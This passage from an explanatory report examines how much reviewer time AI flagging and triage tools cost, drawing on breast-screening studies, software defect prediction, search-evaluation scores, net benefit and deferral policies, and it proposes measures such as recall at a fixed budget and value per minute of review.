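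At Tchou's 23 seconds per case, CAD adds more than six hours of reading to every 1,000 mammograms. If it finds no additional cancers, those hours are wasted, however quickly radiologists dismiss each mark. US clinics adopted it anyway, helped by an extra insurance payment for each use, and by 2012 radiologists were using it to read 83% of screening mammograms.

Newer software makes fewer false marks. *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms* (Mayo, Kent and colleagues, 2019) compared an established CAD product with a newer one that uses deep learning, running both on the same 245 mammograms. The older product made 0.92 false marks per image and the newer one made 0.29, or 69% fewer. Both marked all three cancers in the sample, but three cancers are far too few to compare the products' sensitivity.

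Mayo and colleagues estimated the added time rather than measuring it. They multiplied the number of marks by Tchou's seconds per mark and found that the older product would add 19.9 seconds to a four-image mammogram and the newer one 7.2. Over 100,000 mammograms, that is about 550 hours versus 200. The estimated time falls by 64%, slightly less than the number of marks does, because the newer product mostly removed calcium marks, which are quicker to dismiss.

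### An hour of review per extra cancer

A more recent study, GEMINI, timed the review of AI flags in a working screening service. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The study covered 10,889 women screened in and around Aberdeen, Scotland, in 2023. Two people read each mammogram as usual, and a third decided if they disagreed. An AI system called Mia analyzed the same images, but the readers could not see its results. If the readers decided not to call a woman back but Mia flagged her mammogram, two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the suspicious regions outlined in yellow.

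This happened 1,345 times. The senior readers called back 55 of the women, and 11 of them had cancer. The routine readings had found cancer in another 106 women. In four of the 11 cases, reviewers had earlier decided not to call the woman back during arbitration (further human review to settle a disagreement).

A member of the research team timed the reviews with a stopwatch and recorded each one in a time band. The last column below shows the estimated total time for each band, assuming every review took the band's midpoint time.

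| Length of review | Cases | Women called back | Cancers | Estimated total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 | 3.5 hours |
| 30–60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 | 4.5 hours |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 | 2.9 hours |
| 2–5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 | 0.9 hours |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 | – |

The total is about 12 hours, but it would be 5 if every review took the shortest time in its band and 18 if every review took the longest. Each senior reader present therefore spent roughly one hour per extra cancer, with a range from half an hour to an hour and 40 minutes. If the two or three readers sat through each review together, the reviews took two to three hours of staff time per extra cancer.

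The extra reviews took no more time per cancer found than routine reading did, even though only 11 of Mia's 1,345 flags pointed to cancer, a precision of 0.8%. De Vries and colleagues give 30–60 seconds as the average for a first or second reading at the Aberdeen centre, and cite 59 seconds from another study. At 45 to 59 seconds per reading, reading 10,889 mammograms twice would take about 270 to 360 hours, or around three hours for each of the 106 cancers found.

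De Vries and colleagues also calculated that, at a stricter operating point, Mia would have raised 896 flags instead of 1,345, and the reviews would have found ten of the 11 cancers. The other 449 flags were much less productive than the average, leading to ten call-backs and the detection of one cancer. If they took as long to review as the average flag, each senior reader spent about four hours on them.

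Even a short extra review adds to overall reading time, because it comes on top of the two readings already done. De Vries and colleagues argue otherwise, on the grounds that about 90% of the extra reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading. A different workflow might recover the added time. The study simulated 17 workflows, most of which let Mia replace some second readings. The main one would have kept the extra reviews and still reduced the total number of human readings by 19–31%, depending on how many people took part in each review. The simulations assume that readers would work just as well under the new arrangement.

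The measured time also excluded the work that followed the review. All 55 women had to return for further tests, and 44 of them did not have cancer. For those 44, looking at the mammogram again was not enough to dismiss the flag, so the clinic had to rule out cancer with the further tests. If each visit took one hour of staff time (an invented figure), the visits would take more than four times as long as one senior reader spent on all 1,345 flags.

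A quick dismissal may also be wrong. De Vries and colleagues did not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to show how many of the 1,290 women whose flags the senior readers dismissed later developed cancer. If several did, the readers were too fast, and the figure of an hour per cancer would reflect haste as much as efficiency.

### Why counting false flags is not enough

The Aberdeen reviews varied widely in length. Based on the same midpoints, the average dismissal took about 30 seconds and the average decision to call a woman back took about 75. The slowest tenth of the reviews took up almost a third of the total time. Two tools with the same number of false flags could therefore take up very different amounts of a team's time if one produced more flags that were slow to dismiss.

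How quickly a reviewer can dismiss a false flag depends heavily on the evidence at hand. In 53.6% of the dismissals, the senior readers saw no notable change from the woman's earlier mammograms, which Mia had not used. In another 30.2% the outlined region looked harmless, and in 7.0% the flag had marked calcium in a blood vessel. A reader without the earlier images would have needed another way to settle more than half of the dismissed cases, perhaps by calling the woman back.

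De Vries and colleagues suggest that Mia would create less work if it could use earlier images itself. If it had suppressed every flag that readers dismissed because of earlier images, it would have raised about 690 fewer flags, and its precision would have doubled to 1.7%. At 30 seconds per flag, that would save each senior reader almost six hours. The real saving could be smaller, because comparing two images may be one of the fastest ways to reject a flag. De Vries and colleagues do not break down the times by reason for dismissal, so we cannot tell from their data.

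The time it takes to dismiss a false flag also depends on how the flag reaches the reviewer. A false CAD mark takes about five seconds of one radiologist's time, because the radiologist already has the mammogram open and has just read it. A false flag in Aberdeen took about 30 seconds from each of two or three people, who had to start on the case afresh. Each Aberdeen flag therefore took as much staff time as 12 to 18 CAD marks. A wrong comment on a computer program can take far longer than either to dismiss.

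The usual measure of workload in breast screening, the number of human readings, can overstate the time that extra reviews take. De Vries and colleagues found that the extra reviews added 6% to the number of readings if one person did each review. But these reviews were shorter than ordinary readings, so they added only about 3–4% to the total reading time.

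## Scores that count reviewer time

A score that counts flags can rank the worse tool higher, because some flags take much longer to review than others. In the earlier example of 1,000 items with 20 real problems, suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to confirm a real problem but only three to dismiss a false flag. Tool A is the one from the first example, and tool B raises fewer flags.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
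|---|---|---|
| Real problems flagged | 18 | 14 |
| False flags | 98 | 20 |
| Recall of the tool alone | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | 16% | 41% |
| Minutes on real problems | 180 | 140 |
| Minutes on false flags | 294 | 60 |
| Total minutes | 474 | 200 |

These times are invented, but in practice finds often take longer. In the Aberdeen screening study, decisions to call a woman back took about two and a half times as long as dismissals. Jiang and Allan estimated in *Adaptive Effort for Search Evaluation Metrics* that web searchers spent 9.8 seconds on an irrelevant result and 37.6 on a highly relevant one. The example also assumes that the reviewer recognises every real problem they look at, and that unflagged items take the same ten or three minutes as flagged ones.

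### Problems found per hour

The simplest measure that counts time is:

problems found per reviewer-hour = problems found / hours of review

Tool A scores 18 problems / 7.9 hours, or 2.3 problems per hour, and tool B scores 14 / 3.33, or 4.2. Without a tool, a reviewer would need 3,140 minutes to read everything and would find about 0.4 problems per hour.

Jiang and Allan show that many standard scores for search engines are also ratios of gain to effort, but count the same effort for every result examined. Precision, for example, is the number of useful results divided by the number examined. They recalculated the scores with more effort for relevant results, and compared them with people's ratings of how well they had done in 80 search sessions. For a score that favours highly relevant results near the top of the list, the correlation with these ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.44 when the researchers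 used estimated times as the measure of effort. For plain precision, it fell from 0.33 to 0.23. Counting time therefore doesn't always make a score agree better with users' ratings, although those ratings may be a poor guide to how many problems a reviewer found.

A tool can score well on finds per hour by raising very few flags. A tool that raised only one flag, a correct one, would score six per hour, the maximum possible here, and miss 19 problems. A safer measure is the review time each extra find takes. Moving from tool B to tool A adds 274 minutes of review and four finds, or 68.5 minutes per extra find. This is worthwhile if an escaped problem takes two hours to deal with, but not if it takes half an hour. It is also only possible if the team has the 274 minutes.

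### Recall at a fixed budget

*Recall at a fixed budget* is the share of real problems that the reviewer and tool together catch within a stated number of reviewer-hours. Suppose the budget is 300 minutes and the flags come in no particular order. With tool A, the reviewer gets through 63% of the flags and expects to find 11.4 problems, a recall of 57%. With tool B, the reviewer gets through all the flags in 200 minutes and finds 14 problems, a recall of 70%. If the reviewer spent the other 100 minutes on random unflagged items, they would expect to find only about 0.2 more problems.

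Which tool does better depends on the time budget, so it is better to plot finds against reviewer minutes than to report a single point. The table gives expected finds at five budgets, leaving out the few that reviewers might add in the time left over with tool B.

| Minutes | No tool | Tool A, unranked | Tool A, ranked | Tool B, unranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 200 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
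| 300 | 1.9 | 11.4 | 15.9 | 14.0 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 15.2 | 17.1 | 14.0 |
| 474 | 3.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 |

Without ranking, tool A overtakes tool B at about 369 minutes. The ranked column supposes that tool A also gives each flag a score, and that its 40 highest-scoring flags contain 15 of its 18 real problems. Those 40 flags take 225 minutes. A reviewer who starts with them overtakes tool B after only 210 minutes, although tool A has raised exactly the same flags as before. (The ideal order would put the flags with the most expected value per minute first.)

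Severity can also reverse the result. Suppose two of the 20 problems are serious, and tool A flags both while tool B flags neither. With 300 minutes and unranked flags, reviewers still find fewer problems with tool A, but they have a 63% chance of finding each serious one. Tool A is then better if a serious problem matters more than about three times as much as an ordinary one. If tool B flagged one of the two serious problems, a serious problem would have to matter more than about 11 times as much for tool A to be better.

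Recall at a fixed budget does not reflect how much of the budget reviewers use. At 400 minutes, unranked tool A scores higher, with 15.2 finds to tool B's 14, even though reviewers using tool B need only half the time. An organisation with other work for its reviewers should count the 200 minutes that tool B would leave them.

### Measures from software defect prediction

Researchers who predict which parts of a program contain bugs have long used a form of recall at a fixed budget, but they usually measure the budget in lines of code. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) credits the approach to Kamei and colleagues, who ranked code changes by risk and counted the defects found in the first 20% of lines. They chose 20% because earlier work had found that about a fifth of the code contained most of the defects. *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction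 by reducing ranking errors* (2024) gives the formula as:

recall at 20% effort = k / K

Here k is the number of defective modules (separate parts of the program) inspected within the 20%, and K is the total number of defective modules. A random order would find about 20% of them, so a score is useful only when compared with that baseline. The method in *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (2020) found a median of 26–27% of defective lines in the top 20%, a modest improvement over random order.

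*Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) acknowledges that there is "nothing magical about the number 20%". In the example, if all items are equally long, the reviewer inspects 200 of them, first the flagged ones and then others at random. Combined recall is 91% with tool A and 75% with tool B. But inspecting 200 items takes about 12 hours with either tool, so a team with five hours relying on this score would wrongly choose tool A.

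Lines of code may also be a poor guide to time. Jiang and Allan found almost no correlation (0.02) between the length of a web page and how long people spent on it. They suspect that menus and other navigation text were partly responsible, so the result may not hold for code. *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (2019) also reports the proportion of modules inspected within the 20%. In its example, a reviewer opens 600 modules to find ten defective ones. Working through 600 small modules probably takes longer than reading the same number of lines in a few large ones.

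Another measure, *initial false alarms*, counts the false flags a reviewer checks before reaching the first real problem. *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* uses it because developers may stop following a tool that finds nothing early on. If T true and F false flags come in random order, the expected number is F / (T + 1). That is about five for tool A, or 15 minutes of checking false flags, and just over one for tool B. A tool whose first flag is correct and whose next hundred are wrong gets a perfect score of zero, so this measure should not be used alone.

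Some studies also report P_opt, which summarises the whole curve of defects found against effort:

P_opt = 1 − (area under the best curve − area under the tool's curve) / (area under the best curve − area under the worst curve)

The best curve comes from inspecting code in descending order of actual defect density, and the worst from reversing that order. P_opt doesn't require a cut-off, but it counts performance at review budgets no team will ever use.

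### Time-biased gain

People who use search engines rarely have a fixed budget, and may give up at any moment. Smucker and Clarke (2012), in *Time-Based Calibration of Effectiveness Measures*, built this into a score called *time-biased gain*:

time-biased gain = Σ g_k × D(T_k)

The sum runs over the ranked results, where g_k is the value of result k, T_k is the expected time to reach it, and D(t) is the probability that the user is still searching at time t. This probability halves every h units of time, so D(t) = 2^(−t/h). Clarke (2013) notes in *Time-Biased Gain* that the score has meaningful units, such as the number of relevant documents the user sees.

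For a flagging tool, the score is the number of problems that a reviewer who may stop early is expected to find. Suppose true flags are spread evenly through the list. If half of the reviewers have stopped after two hours, tool B scores 8.3 and tool A scores 6.1. If it takes ten hours for half to stop, tool A scores 13.9 and tool B scores 12.5.

The half-life therefore needs to come from observation. A searcher may leave after one good answer, but a paid reviewer may have to clear the whole list, and a short half-life would then undervalue a thorough tool. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) notes that the approach can also account for a time budget. If D stays at 1 for 300 minutes and then drops to 0, the score is the number of finds in those 300 minutes. D could also represent harm that grows while a problem remains unaddressed.

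A score that counts time can change how developers set up a tool. Clarke (2019), in *Length Normalization in the Era of Neural Rankers*, tuned the same search system once for time-biased gain and once for average precision, a standard score that penalizes a long irrelevant document no more than a short one. The system tuned for average precision still favored long documents, while tuning for time-biased gain almost removed that bias. On a new set of queries, the time-tuned system scored 3.87 expected relevant documents, against 3.42 for the other, but its average precision was lower, at 0.214 against 0.281. A team that tunes a flagging tool on precision could similarly end up with flags that take a long time to dismiss.

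### Work saved over sampling

In a systematic review, researchers screen thousands of article abstracts to find the few dozen studies that answer a medical question. Aaron Cohen and colleagues introduced *work saved over sampling* in 2006 to score software that helps with this:

work saved over sampling = share of items left unread − (1 − recall)

A reviewer who skips a random 10% of the items can expect 90% recall without any tool. The formula therefore subtracts 10 percentage points from the share of items left unread at 90% recall, and 30 points at 70% recall, leaving only the saving that comes from the tool. Tool A leaves 88.4% of items unread at 90% recall and scores 78.4%. Tool B leaves 96.6% unread at 70% recall and scores 66.6%.

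Researchers usually report the score at 95% recall, because few misses are acceptable in a systematic review. To reach that level in the example, the reviewer must find 19 problems, which means also reading unflagged items. If the reviewer reads those in random order, this takes about 295 more items with tool A and 691 more with tool B, and the scores fall to 54% and 23%.

The formula counts items, so it doesn't reflect differences in how long they take to dismiss. It also gives one percentage point of recall the same value as reading 1% of the items, regardless of how much harm a miss causes. Finally, it assumes that the team can finish the work, so Tool A's higher score doesn't help a team that has to stop after 300 minutes.

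### Net benefit

Doctors have a similar problem when they decide whom to treat on the strength of a prediction. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin addressed it in 2006 with *net benefit*, which gives false positives an explicit weight:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

The number of cases is n, and p is the lowest probability of disease at which treatment is worthwhile. A doctor who would treat at a 10% risk but no lower accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so the weight on a false positive is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth.

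For flags, the weight is the time a false flag wastes divided by the net time a true flag saves. If catching a problem saves 120 minutes and confirming it takes ten, the net saving is 110 minutes. A false flag wastes three minutes, so the weight is 3 / 110. Tool A's net benefit is then 15.3 true flags per 1,000 items, and tool B's is 13.5. In time, tool A saves 1,686 minutes and tool B saves 1,480. Tool B is better only if catching a problem saves less than 68.5 minutes, the same break-even point as before.

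This calculation assumes that someone acts on every flag. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models in the presence of resource constraints*, calculate the net benefit that an organisation can realise. In one example, a model recommends patients for intensive care when only three beds are free. Once the beds are full, further correct recommendations bring no benefit.

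The same reasoning applies to reviewer time. With 300 minutes and unranked flags, the team gets only 63% of tool A's benefit, or 1,067 minutes saved. Tool B still saves 1,480 minutes, so it becomes the better choice.

Singh, Shah and Vickers also consider limits that an organisation can exceed at extra cost, for example by converting surgical beds for intensive care. For reviewers, the equivalent might be overtime. If each minute beyond 300 counts as two, reviewing all of tool A's flags saves 1,512 minutes overall, and tool A is narrowly ahead again. A manager should therefore find out whether a review budget is fixed before choosing a tool on that basis.

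Net benefit requires a figure for how much time catching a problem saves. If nobody knows whether that is one hour or ten, it is best to calculate net benefit across that range.

### Review needed to reach a standard

All of these measures can also be reversed, so that they report the effort needed to reach a given recall. *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025), for instance, reports how much code developers must inspect to find 20% of the buggy lines. In the example, reaching 60% combined recall takes 316 minutes with tool A and 171 with tool B. Reaching 80% takes 421 minutes with tool A but about 1,180 with tool B, because tool B's flags run out and the reviewer has to search the unflagged items.

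The share of patient-record audits that clinicians had to review to reach 76% reliability, 39.2% with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5, was a measure of this kind. Chatrath and colleagues asked each system to state its confidence in every verdict. A policy then accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

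Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. With Sonnet 5, c was 70.4% and a works out to about 84%, compared with 60.8% and about 78% for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its correct verdicts from its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did, so more of its verdicts could be accepted without review.

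The researchers chose each threshold using 375 cases, aiming five points above the target, and tested it on another 375. A system passed only if a cautious lower estimate of its reliability reached 76%. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to clinicians and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because its lower estimate was 72.5%.

No clinician took part in the calculation. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%, and repeated the analysis with other values:

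| Assumed success of clinician review | Cases reviewed, GPT-5.4 | Cases reviewed, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

Sonnet 5 needs less review in every row, but the gap shrinks from 27 percentage points to less than two, so the size of its advantage depends heavily on an untested assumption. Even at 90%, Sonnet 5 would lose its advantage in clinician time if its reviewed cases took a third longer on average than GPT-5.4's.

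A single target can also give an unfair ranking. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on the first set of cases, and Qwen's stated confidence was more informative. Yet clinicians had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen's confidence took too few distinct values to set a threshold near the target, so the policy exceeded the target, with an estimated reliability of 87.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence took only five values, and it met the target by sending every case to a clinician. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

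The amount of review also depends on what counts as correct. When the researchers required a sound procedure as well as the right verdict, average review across systems and targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

### Time saved and escaped defects

Lijo's break-even cost of a defect is suited to deciding whether people should use an AI tool at all. It is the average minutes saved per task divided by the excess escaped defects, which is the increase in the share of finished work that contains a defect. If the tool saves time without adding defects, or adds defects without saving time, the decision doesn't require a break-even cost.

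Lijo applies this to a published experiment in which consultants did a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Without AI, they were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. They saved 11.5 minutes but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could detect and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes (11.5 / 0.245). That seems unlikely for most business advice.

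The way an evaluator averages the times also affects the result. Lijo reanalysed data from the AI evaluator METR on 246 programming tasks. Experienced developers using early-2025 AI tools took 19% longer by the average proportional change across tasks, but 24% longer by the change in average hours. Lijo prefers average hours because a manager wants to know how many hours the tool saves or wastes in total, and so defines time saved as 1 − (average time with AI / average time without).

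For the two flagging tools, the break-even point is again 68.5 minutes per missed problem, since switching from tool A to tool B saves 274 minutes but means missing four more problems. With only 300 minutes available, tool B takes less time and finds more problems, so there is no trade-off.

The break-even cost is unreliable when the two defect rates are close. Dividing by their small difference produces a very large number, and a few more audited items could change its sign. The break-even cost also gives every defect the same weight, so a wrong figure in a footnote counts as much as one in the headline.

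### How long a reviewer should check

Lijo also uses the detection curve 1 − e^(−V/κ) to work out how long a person should spend checking AI work. The mathematician Bernard Koopman set out this curve in a 1946 report on search for the US Navy. The curve assumes that a searcher has the same small chance of finding the target in every minute, and κ is the average time to find it.

Suppose a share q of AI drafts contain a defect. After V minutes of checking, the probability that a draft still has an undetected defect is q × e^(−V/κ). Another minute finds it with a probability of about 1/κ times that. If a defect takes R minutes to repair now and c minutes to deal with later, finding it saves c − R. The reviewer should stop when one more minute of checking saves less than a minute on average, which happens when:

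q × e^(−V/κ) = κ / (c − R)

The left side is the rate at which defects escape, and the right side doesn't depend on q. So as long as the AI is bad enough to need checking, improving it reduces the time a reviewer who follows this rule spends but doesn't change the escape rate. With κ at five minutes, R at ten and c at 600, that rate is about 0.85%. The reviewer should check for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are defective and for less than one minute if 1% are.

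In the same model, measuring time alone can mislead. If at least 8.5% of drafts are defective but the reviewer believes the rate is a tenth of the true rate, they save about 12 minutes per draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the extra defects are counted. Anything that makes defects easier to find lowers κ, which reduces the number that escape.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that each draft has at most one defect that matters, detection follows Koopman's law, and repairs always work. They also assume that the reviewer minimises total expected time and decides in advance how long to check. The model has no false alarms, so it omits much of the time reviewers spend using flagging tools. If the detection curve has another shape, the constant escape rate no longer holds exactly. But compared with a reviewer who judges the AI correctly, one who trusts it too much still spends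 no more time checking and lets through at least as many defects.

Lijo tested parts of the model in an experiment, but the reviewers were AI systems, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs that another Claude model had drafted, some with one wrong figure inserted. It could look up nine figures in company filings. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours.

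In one test, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the reviewer knew the true rate, it let no errors through. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and let errors through in 22.5% of briefs. Under the time values in its instructions, making fewer lookups saved 21 minutes per brief, but the errors it let through added 135 minutes per brief.

The reviewer did not make the gradual adjustments in effort that the model predicts. In a separate test with several error rates, it looked up either nothing or everything in 96% of its reviews. Because nine lookups were enough to find every inserted error, the experiment could not show whether the escape rate stays constant when a search has no clear end.

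### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on the decision, and in the example the better tool changes with it.

| Decision | Measure | Better tool, with unranked flags |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a tool for a team with 300 minutes | Recall at a fixed budget, weighted by severity | B, if all problems matter equally |
| Decide whether to pay for more review | Extra minutes per extra find, or net benefit | A, if catching a problem saves more than 68.5 minutes |
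| Reach a required 80% combined recall | Minutes of review needed | A |
| Choose a tool that reviewers may abandon | Time-biased gain, with initial false alarms | B, if half stop within two hours |
| Screen documents where few misses are acceptable | Work saved over sampling at 95% recall | A |

Time saved and excess escaped defects are the right pair of scores for deciding whether to adopt AI at all, and the comparison has to include people working without the tool. Problems found per hour is useful for tracking one tool at a fixed setting, but not for choosing between tools that raise very different numbers of flags.

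An evaluator who doesn't know how others will use the results should publish the whole curve of problems found against reviewer minutes, with the flags in the order reviewers will see them and serious problems counted separately. A buyer can then work out most of the other measures from the curve, using their own budget and their own estimate of how much harm a missed problem does.

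## Choosing what people look at

*Triage* is the use of a tool to decide which items people examine, in what order and how closely. Time spent on one item leaves less for the others. Starting with the items that have the highest risk scores ignores how much harm a problem would do, whether the reviewer would notice it and how long the check would take.

### Value per minute

Reviewing an item prevents harm only if the item has a problem and the reviewer catches it. Write p for the probability of a problem, d for the chance that the reviewer catches a problem that is there, h for the harm that catching it avoids, and t for the review time in minutes. The review avoids p × h × d of harm on average, so:

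value per minute = (p × h × d) / t

The reviewer should start with the items that have the highest value per minute of review and work down until time runs out. If a reviewer spends a minute on an item worth two units of value per minute when one worth five is available, switching would gain three units.

Suppose three code changes await review, and the harm is the time a team would lose if the problem escaped.

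| Change | Chance of a problem | Harm avoided | Chance of catching it | Review time | Expected saving | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten module | 60% | 120 min | 50% | 40 min | 36 min | 0.9 |
| Payment form | 30% | 300 min | 80% | 20 min | 72 min | 3.6 |
| Password setting | 10% | 600 min | 90% | 10 min | 54 min | 5.4 |

A reviewer with 40 minutes who ranks the changes by risk puts the rewritten module first, reads only that, and saves 36 minutes on average. Ranking by value per minute puts the module last, so the reviewer reads the other two changes in 30 minutes and saves 126 minutes on average.

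Ten minutes go unused because the module doesn't fit. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes essentially the same rule and notes that it is a shortcut. Finding the best set of whole items is a "knapsack problem", which can require comparing many combinations. The value lost by using the shortcut is always less than the value of the first item that didn't fit, so the loss matters little to a team with hundreds of short reviews.

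In a long queue, the value per minute of the last item reviewed shows how much more review time would save. If the team stops at items that save three minutes per minute of review, another hour of review would save about three hours. The cut-off rises when the team is busy and falls when it has time to spare, but it should not fall below one. Reviewing the rewritten module, at 0.9, would take more time than it is expected to save.

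Park and colleagues tested their rule on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong. When there was time to review only 144 answers, ranking by risk and ranking by review value each selected about 143 wrong ones. But the evidence supplied a definite correction for only 43 of the wrong answers selected by risk, compared with 102 of those selected by review value.

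No people reviewed the answers, and the test treated every review as equally long, so it covered only part of the rule. The researchers also set the scores for severity and ease of correction by hand, and raising the components of the ease-of-correction score by 0.2 removed the advantage. Because the value ranking favoured errors that were easy to fix, the share of errors left unreviewed, weighted by severity, rose from 55% to 67%.

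### Why probabilities must be calibrated

A tool's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often problems occur, so that about 10% of the items it scores at 10% have a problem. Ranking by risk alone requires only that the scores be in the right order, but the value-per-minute rule multiplies each score by harm, so the size of the scores matters too. If the password setting really had a 1% chance of a problem, its value would be 0.54 a minute and it would drop from first place to last. If every score were twice as high as it should be, the order would stay the same, but the team would review items that aren't worth the time.

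In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when a system relies on a badly calibrated score. A language model answered each question 20 times, and a policy either accepted the most common answer or sent the question to an expert. One policy treated the share of matching answers as the probability that the most common answer was right. It did fairly well on mathematics problems, where agreement was a useful guide to accuracy. On medical questions, agreement was almost uninformative, and the policy's excess loss relative to an ideal policy was 20 to 65 times that of the best of the policies that learned the true accuracies from the experts' answers.

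A team can correct a tool's scores by grouping past items with similar scores and counting the problems in each group. If 200 items with scores near 30% contained 20 problems, the team should treat a score of 30% as a 10% chance of a problem. It has to repeat this when the tool or the work changes. Calibration alone is not enough, because if 2% of items had problems, a tool that scored every item at 2% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the team choose what to read.

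### Clearing items and ranking the rest

The simplest design clears low-risk items without review. The tool scores every item, the team sets a threshold, and people review only the items that score above it. In the 1,000-item example, people using the original tool would review 116 items and skip 884. At ten minutes per item, this saves 147 hours but lets two problems through. If reviewers would have caught both, skipping the 884 items is worthwhile unless each missed problem wastes more than about 74 hours.

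That calculation is valid only as long as the tool's recall doesn't drop. Nobody reads the cleared items, so if a new kind of problem gets low scores, the team may not find out until it has caused harm.

A ranked queue has no fixed threshold. Reviewers take items from the top and stop when their time runs out, so the amount of review adjusts to the staff available. But if one type of problem always scores low, reviewers never reach it. In the test by Park and colleagues, 60 of the wrong answers overstated how widely a finding applied. The value ranking placed all 60 below the cut-off because they were hard to correct from the evidence. A team can prevent this by reserving some time for each type of problem. Low-ranked items may also wait indefinitely, which is serious when harm grows with delay.

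### Escalating doubt and disagreement

Another design lets the tool decide the clear cases in both directions and sends the uncertain ones to people. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) applies this to academic conferences with spare reviewer time. An AI model compares submissions in pairs to estimate which are close to the acceptance line, and those papers get the extra reviews.

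The gain depends on how well the model finds the borderline papers. Suppose a conference has 10,000 submissions, of which 1,000 are truly borderline, and can afford 1,000 extra reviews. Random allocation would reach 100 borderline papers. If the model's selection reaches 500, and an extra review is ten percentage points more likely to correct the decision on a borderline paper than on a clear one, the conference makes about 40 more correct decisions. (These numbers are invented.)

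A model's uncertainty is an incomplete guide to where people can help. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) criticises rankings based on entropy, a standard measure of that uncertainty, because they ignore both the stakes and what the person would add. Its alternative predicts how a person might respond to each case, works out whether that response would change the decision, and ranks cases by the expected gain. A case therefore gets low priority if the person would be as uncertain about it as the model is. Escalating only uncertain cases also means that the model's confident mistakes never reach a person.

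Comparing two models can expose some of those mistakes. Both models judge every item, the system accepts their verdict when they agree, and a person decides when they don't. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of items and are both wrong on 1%. If each model shares half its mistakes with the other, they disagree on only 10% of items but are both wrong on 5%. People then review fewer items, but the system accepts five times as many wrong answers. A low rate of disagreement may therefore mean that the models make the same mistakes.

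Models that share training data or methods may well make the same mistakes. As an extreme case, Saketos and colleagues compared 20 answers from the same model to each medical question. When all 20 agreed, they were right only 79% of the time with one model and 68% with a smaller one. A system that escalated only disagreements would have accepted the wrong answers in these unanimous cases.

### Replacing one of two reviewers

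In screening services where two people read every mammogram, as in Aberdeen, a tool can replace the second reader. The person and the tool judge the images separately, their verdict stands when they agree, and another person reviews the rest. For 1,000 mammograms, two human readers would make 2,000 initial readings. With the tool, one person makes 1,000 readings and, if the two disagree on 10%, another person reviews 100, for a total of 1,100. Trials in breast screening have tested arrangements like this.

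This design also fails when the person and the tool miss the same problem. The result depends heavily on arbitration, because the tool's correct flags help only if the arbitrator accepts them. Human readers already face this problem. In the Aberdeen study, arbitration had earlier dismissed four of the 11 extra cancers. The first reader should record a verdict before seeing the tool's, or the two judgements will not be independent.

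### Reserving time for random checks

All these designs steer people away from some items, so a team needs another way to learn about them. It can reserve part of its review budget, perhaps 5% or 10%, for a random sample of all items, including those the tool cleared. The team can then check whether the scores are still calibrated, and may find problems that the tool misses.

Without such checks, an early mistake can persist. In the simulations by Saketos and colleagues, the system learned whether an answer was right only if it sent the question to an expert. After a few correct answers at one confidence level, a policy that relied on simple averages could start accepting every answer at that level and never collect the evidence that would prove it wrong. The researchers' method avoids this by assuming low accuracy until experts have checked enough cases.

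Checking only the most suspicious items is a poor way to choose what people look at. In *STRAL*, Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues (2026) tested a system that screens computer-security alerts and updates itself from newly labelled examples. Half of the examples came from alerts near the threshold and half from those with the highest scores. On one dataset, recall rose from 36.1% to 40.3%, but the updated system missed 40.1% of the important alerts that the original had caught. It caught 3,000 others that the original had missed, while false positives rose by 151%. Each update used only the latest batch of labels, so the choice of examples may not be the only cause of these changes. The result still shows why a team should check which problems a retrained tool catches, as well as how many.

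Random checks rarely find problems. The 884 cleared items in the running example contain two problems, and checking 50 of the items takes more than eight hours and has an 11% chance of finding at least one. Those hours look wasted under the value-per-minute rule because it doesn't count what the team learns about the tool.

### Learning to defer

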